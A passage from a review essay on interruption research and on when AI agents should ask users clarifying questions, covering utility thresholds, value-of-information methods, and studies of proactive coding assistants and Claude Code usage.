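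A model trained on other people may also misjudge a particular user. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible therefore built *BusyBody*, which trains a separate model for each user. During training, it occasionally asks the user how interruptible she is. Afterwards it predicts the cost of interrupting her from her recent computer activity, whether she is in a meeting, her location and the time of day. The drawback is that the training questions are themselves interruptions. Later researchers developed methods for choosing when to ask, weighing the disruption of each question against how much the answer would improve the model.

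A person may stay busy for a long time, so these systems also need a limit on how long they wait. Under *bounded deferral*, an alert that arrives while the user is busy waits until she is free or a maximum delay has passed. Oasis works the same way. An agent could set the limit based on what work the delay holds up, perhaps two minutes if it has nothing else to do and an hour if it can go on formatting the sales report.

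When Iqbal and Bailey reviewed systems of this kind in 2010, nobody had yet shown that interruptions were less disruptive at the moments the systems chose. Researchers had tested how accurately the models predicted the user's state, which is a necessary first step, but a system can predict that state correctly and still do little to help the user.

### Lamps, silence and batches in everyday use

Some simpler systems have been tested for longer in everyday life. FlowLight is a small traffic-light-coloured lamp on an office worker's desk that turns red when mouse and keyboard activity suggests the person is busy. In *Reducing Interruptions at Work*, Züger, Corley and colleagues (2017) gave it to 449 people in 12 countries, including software developers, and found that it reduced interruptions by 46 percent. Most participants kept using it.

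The lamp resembles the vests that nurses wore to discourage interruptions, which made no detectable difference in the French trial. The lamp may have done better because software developers' colleagues can put off a question more often than patients can. People who had agreed to put a lamp on their desks, and whose colleagues had all heard what it was for, may also have become more careful about interruptions regardless of its colour. Fewer interruptions do not necessarily mean higher productivity. But FlowLight does show that a crude estimate from mouse and keyboard activity can be useful in a working office, perhaps because a colleague who sees a red lamp can still decide that her question is urgent. An agent that received the same signal would have to judge the urgency itself.

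Turning notifications off altogether is simpler still. In a two-week study, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) looked at what computer users did without e-mail alerts. Some concentrated better, but others checked their inboxes more often. Users knew that the alerts disrupted them but still wanted them, because otherwise they had to keep checking. A developer whose agent never notifies her could likewise end up checking its window every few minutes in case it has stopped.

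Many smartphone users deal with notifications in the middle of a task for their own reasons, which also fits poorly with the idea that every message should wait for a breakpoint. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *I Want It to Do More Than Deliver* that researchers have mostly tested features they thought of themselves. Their study instead asked users what they would want from an intelligent notification system, and its title suggests that they want more than good timing. Timing also matters when AI assistants offer suggestions to programmers, who may welcome one while stuck and resent it while typing.

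Batching is a compromise between constant alerts and none. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, randomly assigned 237 smartphone users to receive notifications as usual, in batches, or not at all. Those who received them in three batches a day felt more attentive, productive and in control of their phones, and were in a better mood, than those who received them as usual. Those who received none had few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and fear of missing out. Holding messages back can therefore do harm, at least when people don't know when they will hear anything.

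The results are self-reported, and participants knew which group they were in. Even so, they make scheduled interruptions look much better than McFarlane's game did, probably because most phone messages can wait until lunch with little loss, whereas diplomats were falling throughout the game. An agent's question is somewhere in between. If the developer's agent saved its questions for three fixed times a day, she would have long stretches of the morning without interruptions, but a question that came up at 10:14 could leave the sales report untouched until noon.

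## LookOut and later rules for acting or asking

Whether to ask a question at all, rather than when, depends on how disruptive the interruption is likely to be, how likely a wrong guess is, and how much harm a wrong guess would do. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), several years before his work on Bayesphone, Horvitz combined these quantities in a calendar assistant called LookOut.

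### Doing nothing, asking or acting

LookOut ran alongside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an e-mail, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that she would want to look at her calendar or schedule an appointment. Horvitz trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. An e-mail proposing lunch on Thursday at noon would get a high probability, and a newsletter would get a low one.

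If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still click its icon. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to check and edit. If it was in between, LookOut asked her, in a dialogue box or through an animated character that spoke and listened for answers such as "yeah" or "go away". If she was too busy to reply, the character waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

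Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected *utility*, a number between 0 and 1 for how good an outcome is for the user. Each option can turn out in two ways, depending on whether she wants an appointment. If *p* is the probability that she does, then

EU(nothing) = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

EU(ask) = p × u(ask, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(ask, unwanted)

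EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

On a graph with *p* along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. The line for acting starts low, since a needless appointment is a nuisance, and ends high. The line for doing nothing starts high and ends low. The line for asking typically lies between them at both ends, because a needless question is less of a nuisance than a needless appointment, but a question followed by an appointment is a little worse than the appointment alone. Two options are equally good where their lines cross, which is at

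p = (loss if unwanted) / (loss if unwanted + gain if wanted)

Here the loss and the gain are the differences in utility from choosing the more active of the two options.

The thresholds are easier to see if we count only losses. Let *M* be the loss when LookOut does nothing and the user wanted an appointment, and *W* the loss when it makes one she did not want. Suppose a question causes a loss of *c* whatever she answers, and that LookOut then does as she says. The expected loss is *pM* for doing nothing, *c* for asking and (1 − *p*)*W* for acting. Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *c/M*, and better than acting when *p* is below 1 − *c/W*. The table shows the result for the invented values *M* = 3 and *W* = 6.

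| Cost of asking | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.83 | p above 0.83 |
| 1.5 | p below 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.75 | p above 0.75 |
| 2 | p below 0.67 | never | p above 0.67 |

As the penalty for asking, *c*, rises, the range of probabilities in which LookOut should ask shrinks from both ends. Its width is 1 − *c/M* − *c/W*, which reaches zero when *c* equals *MW*/(*M* + *W*), or 2 in this example. At *p* = 0.67, LookOut would lose 2 points on average whether it acted or not. At any other probability, the better of those two options loses less, so a question can never save more than 2 points on average.

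The cost of asking rarely rises alone. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is also worse when the user is concentrating on something else. If both *c* and *W* double, from 1 and 6 to 2 and 12, the threshold for acting stays at 0.83, but the threshold for asking rises from 0.33 to 0.67. LookOut should then keep quiet in many cases where it would otherwise have asked, and act without asking in the same cases as before. When the user is in a hurry, the threshold for helping falls, because she loses more if the system fails to help.

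When an action may need permission, an AI agent has the same three options. It can leave the old database table alone, ask about it or delete it. When a request is ambiguous, the agent usually has only two options, asking or guessing. It can't produce a daily sales report, for example, without choosing a time zone. There is then only one threshold, and the agent should ask when the chance of a wrong guess is greater than the break-even probability, *c/W*.

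LookOut also reduced *W*. If it could not identify a day and time, it showed the most relevant week instead of guessing an hour, and even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right place in her calendar. Horvitz recommends that systems in general do less, but do it correctly, when they are unsure. He does not report an experiment testing whether LookOut left its users better off overall.

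Recent work on AI assistants that offer help unprompted uses the same reasoning. *PRISM* (2026) describes a gate that decides whether an assistant should speak. Its threshold depends on the probability that the user needs help and on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed opportunity. PRISM separately estimates whether the user would accept the help, because a developer may need help with a failing test but not want it in the middle of a delicate edit.

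### What an answer is worth

LookOut's question had two possible answers, and either one settled the matter. But an agent may have several interpretations of a request and several possible questions, some of which would settle only part of the uncertainty. To choose among the questions, it can compare their *value of information*, the expected improvement in the outcome from having an answer before acting. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1960s.

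Suppose the agent assigns a 60 percent probability to the developer wanting New York time, 30 percent to UTC and 10 percent to London time. The report is worth 10 points if the zone is right and nothing if it is wrong. If the agent guesses New York, it can expect 6 points. If it asks which zone she wants, it can expect 10, so the question is worth 4. If it asks only "Is it UTC?", she will say yes 30 percent of the time. Otherwise the agent will choose New York, which will be right in six cases out of seven. The expected score across both answers is 9, so this question is worth 3.

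In general, the value of a question *q* is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b after answer y) − V(b)

where *b* is the agent's set of probabilities for what the user wants, *V(b)* is the expected utility of the best action given those probabilities, and *p(y)* is the probability of answer *y*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that subtracts a fixed cost *c* from the value of each question it could ask. It asks the question with the largest remainder, then recalculates, and acts once no question is worth more than it costs.

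A language model makes all the estimates. It assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and proposes a few questions. For each question, it predicts what the user would answer under each possibility, then re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received that answer. Dong and colleagues allowed only yes/no and multiple-choice questions to keep the number of possible answers manageable.

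Dong and colleagues tested the agent on three kinds of task. In a version of the game 20 Questions, it had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point, or diagnose one of 15 diseases from real doctor-patient conversations for 10 points. In the flight task, it saw five of a user's earlier choices and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. In the shopping task, they removed details from requests, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt", and another model scored the purchase between 0 and 1.

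The table compares the agent with four simpler methods, all using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Each score is what the agent earned minus the cost of its questions. The scores for 20 Questions are totals for ten animal games and one diagnosis. For the methods with a fixed number of questions or a confidence threshold, the table gives the best result from the several settings Dong and colleagues tried.

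| Method | 20 Questions, c = 0.01 | 20 Questions, c = 0.05 | Flights, c = 0.01 | Flights, c = 0.05 | Shopping, c = 0.01 | Shopping, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Model asks if it sees a need | 10.26 | 2.89 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Fixed number of questions | 14.40 | 8.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Ask until confident enough | 11.49 | 7.84 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
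| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The value-of-information agent came first or tied for first in four of the six columns, without tuning. Asking as many questions as the rules allowed did slightly better in 20 Questions when the penalty per question was low, and never asking did slightly better in the shopping task when the penalty was high. Dong and colleagues count their method as matching or beating the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which must include some near ties.

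The method's main advantage over a confidence threshold is that it accounts for the stakes. Dong and colleagues describe one animal game and one diagnosis in which each question carried a penalty of 0.05. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after 8 questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, though it was only 55 percent confident. A rule of asking until 90 percent confident would have needed 17 questions to reach the same guess. In the diagnosis, that rule stopped after 9 questions with the wrong disease, while the value-of-information agent asked 13 and changed its answer. These are selected cases, but the difference arises for a general reason, which is that an extra ten percentage points of confidence are worth ten times as much when the reward for a correct answer is ten times as large.

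The agent's estimates can be too high or too low. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dong and colleagues varied the penalty for each question in 20 Questions from 0.01 to 0.20. The agent beat the best tuned alternative by 0.34 points at a penalty of 0.01 and by 1.36 at 0.05, but scored 0.90 lower at 0.10 and 0.96 lower at 0.20. At the highest penalty, its final score was negative, so it must have asked questions that were not worth the penalty. Inaccurate probability estimates may be part of the reason, since the models' estimates were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

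In the flight task, by contrast, the agent seems to have asked too little. GPT-4.1 scored 0.25 when it decided whether to ask using the true cost of 0.05 per question. When it used a cost of 0.01 instead, it asked more and scored 0.28, even after deducting the true cost of each question. One explanation is that the rule evaluates only the next question, so it can undervalue a question that helps only in combination with the one after it.

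### Acting first and being corrected

In these tasks, the agent's first action was final, but a developer can often look at a report and tell the agent to use a different time zone. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such corrections in a method called REVOIR, which compares the value of asking first with the value of acting now, receiving a correction if one comes, and trying again.

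We can see the effect with a simplified version of their calculation. Let *q* be the chance that the guess is wrong, *r* the chance that the user notices a wrong guess in time, *k* the cost of correcting it and *W* the loss if nobody corrects it. Asking is worthwhile when

c < q × (r × k + (1 − r) × W)

The question is worth *qW*, as before, if the user never notices (*r* = 0), but only *qk* if she always notices (*r* = 1). Asking then can't leave her better off if correcting a wrong guess is no more trouble than answering the question, because she would have to answer every time but make a correction only when the guess was wrong.

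The sales report could fall at either extreme. If the developer sees Tuesday evening's orders under Wednesday in the first report, telling the agent to use New York time takes her about as long as answering its question would have. If the report looks plausible and the finance department uses it for a month, *r* was low and *k* is now high.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One is about who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. A language model played a user with one meaning in mind, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In half of the tests the first answer was final, and in the other half the simulated user could correct it up to five times.

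The table shows results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the tightest limits on message length. ReAct is a common way of running agents in which the model writes a sentence of reasoning before each step and decides for itself whether to ask. The two methods based on uncertainty use the same estimates of what the user might mean as REVOIR does.

| Method | Questions, answer final | Score, answer final | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score, corrections allowed |
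|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| Maximise information gain | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Ask until certain enough | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct it, while the other methods that ask questions asked more. Its total of questions and corrections rose slightly here, from 1.94 to 2.24, but fell with looser length limits, in one case from 5.57 to 3.85. The methods that ask questions have similar scores, with ReAct's marginally the highest, so REVOIR's advantage with this model is that it asks less of the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that with two larger models, ReAct rarely asked questions and gave worse answers than REVOIR.

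REVOIR probably overestimates how often real people will correct it. It sets the chance of a correction to one minus the probability of its most likely interpretation, which assumes that the user will correct it about as often as it is wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read some of the conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The human and simulated verdicts agreed in 72 of 89 conversations, but people would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. The researchers report that six of the simulator's stricter verdicts concerned answers that looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. A real user might have accepted such an answer and never corrected it, as the developer could with a sales report that has the right columns and plausible totals.

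Another result suggests an option missing from these rules, which is to answer at once and cover several interpretations. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did this when it had some room to reason, and it scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. In one answer, it listed the actors who had played Santa in four versions of the story. The judge did not penalise length, so the comparison favours these long answers, but the approach is sensible when covering every interpretation takes little work. The developer's agent could include the daily totals for both New York time and UTC, and she could delete the column she did not want.

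The second evaluation used ADAPT, a simulated household in which an agent prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of those preferences that the result satisfies. There were no corrections, and REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking.

With examples of other users' preferences to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 58.8 percent of preferences for users who appeared in the examples and 56.0 percent for new users. A model that earlier researchers had specially trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied 51.5 and 49.5 percent, about the same as an agent that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions. This is strong evidence that many of the always-asking agent's questions were useless, but weaker evidence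 for the rule about when to stop, because REVOIR also tracks each preference separately and chooses its questions differently, and either could account for part of the improvement.

### Certainty that changes nothing

Many systems ask the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, usually measured as *information gain*, in bits. The result of a fair coin toss gives one bit, and an answer the agent had already rated as probable gives less.

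Suppose the developer's agent thinks the finance and sales departments are equally likely to read the report. It is also 95 percent sure that the software does not use the business day to decide when a payment is late. Asking about the readers would gain one bit of information, while asking about late payments would gain only 0.29 bits on average. But if the agent would write the same report for either department, learning who the readers are would not change what it does. Asking about late payments would prevent wrong charges in one case out of twenty. An agent that maximised information gain would therefore interrupt the developer to ask about the readers when it should ask about late payments.

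A user's answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their calculation that rewards certainty instead of doing the task well. They compared this version, the "maximise information gain" row in the table above, with REVOIR. With the loosest length limits and no corrections, it asked 9.06 questions per conversation and scored 0.536, while REVOIR asked 5.57 and scored 0.553. Under a tighter limit, the information-gain version scored 0.540 with 5.32 questions, so asking nearly four more made it more certain of the user's meaning without improving its answers.

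The two aims often coincide, so information gain does reasonably well. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) brings them closer by scoring a question on how far the answer moves the model's probabilities towards what the user wants. It also allows a question only when the agent expects the answer to improve its next use of a tool, which would rule out the question about who reads the report.

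### Where the cost of asking came from

All of these rules need a number for the cost of a question. The table shows how the researchers chose it.

| System | Cost of asking | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut | Utilities for a wanted and an unwanted question | Defaults, or values set by the user |
| Dong and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.20 per question, where success earns up to 1 or 10 | Chosen by the researchers |
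| REVOIR, ambiguous questions | Nothing up to a word limit, then rising to 1 at twice the limit | Word limits chosen by the researchers |
| REVOIR, household tasks | 0.0005 per question | Set very low to match earlier methods that ignored cost |

None of the numbers came from measuring how much a question burdens a person. Horvitz did record how long several users spent reading an e-mail before they called up the calendar, and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a point. LookOut used this result to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading, but the result didn't measure how much an unwanted offer would bother the user. Users could also skip the utilities and set the two thresholds themselves, which may be easier than putting a number on annoyance.

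Dong and colleagues acknowledge that assigning the same penalty to every question is a simplification, and suggest research with users as a next step. The experiments on interruption indicate that questions asked together disrupt work less than questions spread out. If the agent asks three questions in a row, the developer has to leave her proposal and find her place again only once, and the second and third questions add mainly the time to read and answer them. If the agent asks them an hour apart, she has to resume her work three times. A fixed penalty treats both cases alike, so it gives the agent no reason to group its questions.

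REVOIR's word limits cause a different problem. In the main experiments, the agent could write 100 words and the user 50 in each message without a penalty. The agent could therefore ask "Which time zone defines a business day?", or ten questions of the same length, without a penalty. A word limit accounts for the effort of reading and typing, but when a busy developer gets a short question, much of the burden may come from stopping and resuming other work.

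The choice matters because the best policy depends on it. In Dong and colleagues' cost comparison, the best simple method was to keep asking until 90 percent confident at a cost of 0.01, and never to ask at a cost of 0.20. The cost and the value of the answer may also change during a job. For example, an answer about time zones is most useful before the agent has built anything on a guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that such frameworks predict that timing should matter but do not measure how much.

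## Programmers interrupted by AI assistants

In several recent experiments, an AI assistant addressed programmers unprompted, and the results give some evidence of how much a question disturbs the user. In most of these experiments, however, the assistant offered help that the programmer could ignore, while an agent that has stopped work needs an answer.

### A talkative assistant

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 computer science students each write three small Python programs, such as an event scheduler or a budget tracker. Students had up to 30 minutes per program and used a different version of an AI assistant for each. All three versions ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. PromptOnly responded only to the student's messages and to comments in the code. CodeGhost also sent messages and edited the code unprompted. Codellaborator did this too, and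 also showed a second cursor where it was working and let the student attach a conversation to a particular line.

Pu and colleagues drew partly on interruption research to choose when the two proactive versions could step in. The triggers were finishing a block of code, running the program, pasting several lines, writing a comment, keeping code selected for 15 seconds and doing nothing for 30 seconds.

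| | PromptOnly | CodeGhost | Codellaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption, as rated by students (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of what the assistant was doing (1 to 7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Time to take in one response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |

Students found both proactive versions more disruptive than PromptOnly. Pu and colleagues credit the visible cursor and the attached conversations with reducing the disruption, but the difference between 4.61 and 3.78 was not statistically significant (p = .131). With only 18 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

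The proactive versions saved students about 15 seconds of reading and thinking per exchange. Pu and colleagues suggest this was because the help suited what the student was doing at the time. The unprompted messages may also have contained less. But students took 16 minutes and 46 seconds on average to finish, with no significant difference between the versions.

The two proactive versions intervened 398 times over 36 programming tasks, or about once every minute and a half. That is slightly more often than the pretend supervisor interrupted people in Mark and colleagues' 2008 experiment. Students engaged with 53 percent of the interventions and ignored or missed 35 percent. Pu and colleagues classed the other 12 percent as disruptions because the student turned to the assistant, found its action unhelpful and dismissed or undid it. They did not count a message that broke a student's concentration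 but was useful, so the share of interventions that broke concentration was probably higher than 12 percent.

The results agree only partly with breakpoint research. Students engaged with 73 percent of the interventions after a multi-line change and 67 percent of those after a program run, both natural pauses. But they ignored about half of those that came after they finished a block of code. Many of these messages only acknowledged the block and offered more help, and a programmer who has just finished one block may already be thinking about the next. Inactivity was also a poor trigger, because students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. An agent that assumes programmers are free when they stop typing will sometimes interrupt them while they are concentrating.

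Pu and colleagues also report that 33 percent of disruptions occurred while students were writing planned features, more than at any other stage. But this stage also accounted for 38 percent of all exchanges, so its share of disruptions was slightly lower than its share of exchanges. The gap was larger for debugging, which accounted for 26 percent of exchanges and only 7 percent of disruptions. A student whose program has just failed wants to know why, so a message about the failure is relevant to what she is already doing.

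### More tests passed, but more annoyance

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a larger sample of 65 students in *Need Help?*. Each student programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The proactive assistant added a few suggestions to the chat panel, such as a bug fix or a new feature, and summarised each in a sentence that the student could expand. It waited until the student had paused for five seconds and usually left at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions.

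The basic version was called Suggest. The Suggest and Preview version could also show how a change would look in the student's code. The Persistent Suggest version shortened the wait from 20 seconds to five, offered five suggestions at a time instead of three, and left out some of the guidance in the model's instructions.

| Version | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
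|---|---|---|
| Suggest | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggest and Preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent Suggest | 11.6% | 47% |

The students' programs passed more tests with every proactive version than with the ordinary chat assistant, but only the proactive versions could see the students' code. One student called the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" for this reason. Some of the improvement may therefore come from access to the code, and a chat assistant with the same access might have done as well without interrupting anyone.

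Fewer than half of the students preferred Persistent Suggest, even though it helped them pass more tests. Some found it distracting and annoying. People may turn off an agent even when it is helping them. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) uses the 90 and 47 percent figures to contrast an assistant that takes account of the programmer's state with a persistent one. But the two versions also differed in their instructions and number of suggestions, so we can't tell how much of the annoyance was due to timing.

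Most students welcomed suggestions after a five-second pause, while those in the other experiment disliked messages after 30 seconds of inactivity. This may be because the help appeared differently. Chen and colleagues' assistant kept its suggestions folded up in a side panel and discarded them if the student began typing before they were ready, whereas CodeGhost could change the code while the student was working on it. The folded suggestions were close to what McFarlane called a negotiated interruption, which his participants also tended to prefer.

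### Five days in a professional editor

In both experiments, students did assigned tasks. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied professional developers doing their own work. They added a proactive assistant to Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, and asked developers to use it for five working days. Fifteen developers completed the surveys, and the usage logs came from 18 machines.

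The assistant offered to improve the code after a developer made a *commit* (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history), declined an edit the assistant had proposed, or sent a request it classed as unclear. Developers opened the suggestions for 52 percent of the 155 offers after commits, 46 percent of the 35 after unclear requests and 31 percent of the 39 after declined edits. They dismissed 62 percent of the offers after declined edits. The figures for opened suggestions don't show how many were accepted.

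The gap between 52 and 31 percent can't be attributed to timing alone. Kuo and colleagues reasonably interpret their results as consistent with breakpoint research, which predicts that people will be more receptive after a commit than in the middle of an edit. But a developer who has just declined an edit has also just turned down help from the same AI, and one participant said that the follow-up felt "like advertisement". The offers also differed in content, since after a commit the assistant proposed a review of finished work. Bailey and Konstan could separate timing from content because they used the same interrupting tasks in both of their groups.

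The gap is also uncertain because developers declined so few edits. Even if every offer were independent, the 21-point difference would have a margin of error of about 17 points, and the true margin is probably wider because each developer received several offers.

Engagement stayed fairly stable over the five days, which is some evidence against a pure novelty effect. But the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8. If the developers who disliked the assistant stopped using it, engagement among the rest would have stayed stable even as interest declined.

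Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to a suggestion when the assistant started the conversation, compared with 101 seconds when they started it themselves. This resembles the time savings in Pu and colleagues' experiment and has a similar weakness. When developers asked for help, 42 percent of the answers were example code that they had to adapt, compared with 15 percent of the unprompted suggestions. The rest were mostly ready-made changes, which take less effort to judge. Timing also stopped when developers accepted or copied a suggestion, so the 45 seconds don't include any time they needed to return to their work.

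### Suggestions, questions and permission prompts

The developer in the middle of her proposal can dismiss an offer to tidy up some code and lose only a few seconds and perhaps her train of thought, but if she dismisses the question about the time zone, the agent has to wait or guess. The 62 percent dismissal rate for suggestions therefore may not apply to an agent's questions.

Disruption ratings for suggestions may overstate or understate how disruptive questions are. A question usually takes more effort because the developer has to recall the task and make a decision, while she can ignore a suggestion at a glance. But a question concerns work she asked for, so she may mind it less than an unwanted offer of help.

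The offers after unclear requests come closest to clarifying questions in these studies. For example, a developer might ask the AI to fix a problem without giving the error message. One participant was surprised that the AI needed more than the single word "simplify". But these developers had just sent their requests and were probably still looking at the editor, so many of them were hardly interrupted, unlike the developer who has turned to her proposal.

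The students in Pu and colleagues' study also got something like permission prompts. The assistant had instructions to make clear whether it was acting or waiting for approval, so it often asked for confirmation. Students appreciated the chance to approve or stop an action, but they sometimes had to confirm trivial ones, such as renaming a variable. The disruption ratings combine these requests with suggestions and direct edits, so they don't show how much the requests contributed.

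Approving an action properly can take much more effort than pressing a button. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 83 percent of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but half of all 203 respondents said this and also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. These activities include understanding and checking work that the developer did not do. When a permission prompt appears for deleting an old database table, a developer can click "yes" in a second, but to answer responsibly she may have to find out what still uses the table. A study that timed only the click would miss most of this work.

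### Waiting for a question that may not come

An agent can also disturb its user without asking anything. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* reports an experiment in which 16 employees of a large technology company used agents to make short videos or small web programs. A typical wait for the agent lasted a little over a minute. With the ordinary interface, participants left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits, often to read messages or do other work. Six participants described having to break off a side task to check whether the agent had stalled or needed input.

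This fits Bailey and Konstan's suggestion that people who expect an interruption reserve some attention for it. A penalty applied only when the agent asks would omit that reserved attention, and an agent that asks rarely but unpredictably might still keep its user tense.

The same participants tried Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that listed decisions the agent had made without instructions and let them ask about its work. With Sidecar, they left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits. Their median rating of how fragmented their attention felt dropped from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale. Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working.

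A panel like this could list "business day: UTC" among the choices made for the sales report. The developer would then be more likely to catch a wrong guess in time, and she could correct it without the agent having to stop. But looking at the panel would take effort. Participants' median rating of mental demand doubled with Sidecar, from 2.5 to 5. Each of them used it for only about 15 minutes on an assigned task, and five said its novelty was a reason for their interest.

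### The time to resume after an agent's question

None of these studies timed how long programmers take to resume their own work after answering an agent. *Souffleur* (2026) reports an experiment on the reverse case, measuring how soon people resumed a spoken conversation with an AI after an interruption of 60 to 74 seconds. The median lag was 2.9 seconds with an ordinary voice assistant and 3.3 seconds with one that added a display for quick glances, with no reliable difference between them. These times are similar to the resumption lags in laboratory tasks. But the AI conversation was the primary task, and a conversation is easier to resume than a half-written argument in a proposal because almost any remark can restart it.

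*EditFlow* (2026), a paper on systems that recommend code edits, borrows the office workers' return time in place of a direct measurement. It gives 23 minutes and 15 seconds as the average time developers need to fully resume a task, and calls this a "recovery tax", but the office workers spent most of that time on other work.

Asking developers how disruptive a question was would not fully solve the problem either. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 people read code with and without AI help, which they requested themselves. As they read, they reacted to a repeated signal, a standard test in which slower reactions indicate a heavier mental load. Their reaction times differed clearly between the two conditions (p < .001), but their ratings of workload did not (p = .18). The reaction test may have been more sensitive partly because it produced 8,048 measurements, while each person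 filled in only a few questionnaires. Still, a small study that relied on ratings alone could have missed the difference.

A direct test would combine existing methods. Programmers would do their own work while an agent carried out a separate task for them, and the agent would ask the same necessary question either at a breakpoint in their work or in the middle of an edit. The researchers would time the answer and the next several actions, as Altmann and Trafton did, and count mistakes in the programmer's own work. The experiment would also have to run for weeks, so that the novelty wore off and people learned how often the agent asks and whether its questions are worth answering.

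## One person answering many agents

The programmers in these experiments each had one assistant. Many developers now run several agents at once, so two may be waiting for answers at the same time, one about which time zone defines a business day and the other about whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each question may be reasonable on its own, but the developer can answer only one at a time.

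### How often the agent stops and how often users step in

The largest set of figures on agents' questions comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which Anthropic analysed records of how people use its AI model, Claude, and its coding agent, Claude Code. It measured Claude Code's work in turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Users are most likely to be busy or away during these long turns.

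In 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users stopped it. Both happened more on harder tasks, but the agent's questions increased faster. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can tell to some extent when it is uncertain. That is plausible, since complex requests leave more unspecified. But complex tasks probably also take longer, so even an agent that stopped at random might stop more often during them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may prompt some of the stops.

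The table shows the most common reasons for both kinds of stop. Claude itself identified them by reading the sessions.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users stopped the agent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
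| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent clearly could have guessed instead of asking in only 48 percent of its stops, when it offered a choice between approaches or needed a vague request clarified. It can't guess a password or a test result, though it might not need to ask for a result if it could run the test itself. For these stops, giving the agent the right access beforehand would prevent more interruptions than a better rule for when to ask. The 11 percent of stops for approval probably leaves out the permission prompts that Claude Code shows by default before each action, which would be far more common.

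Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users stopped the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to stop the agent halfway because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have replaced permission prompts with monitoring, which also takes attention.

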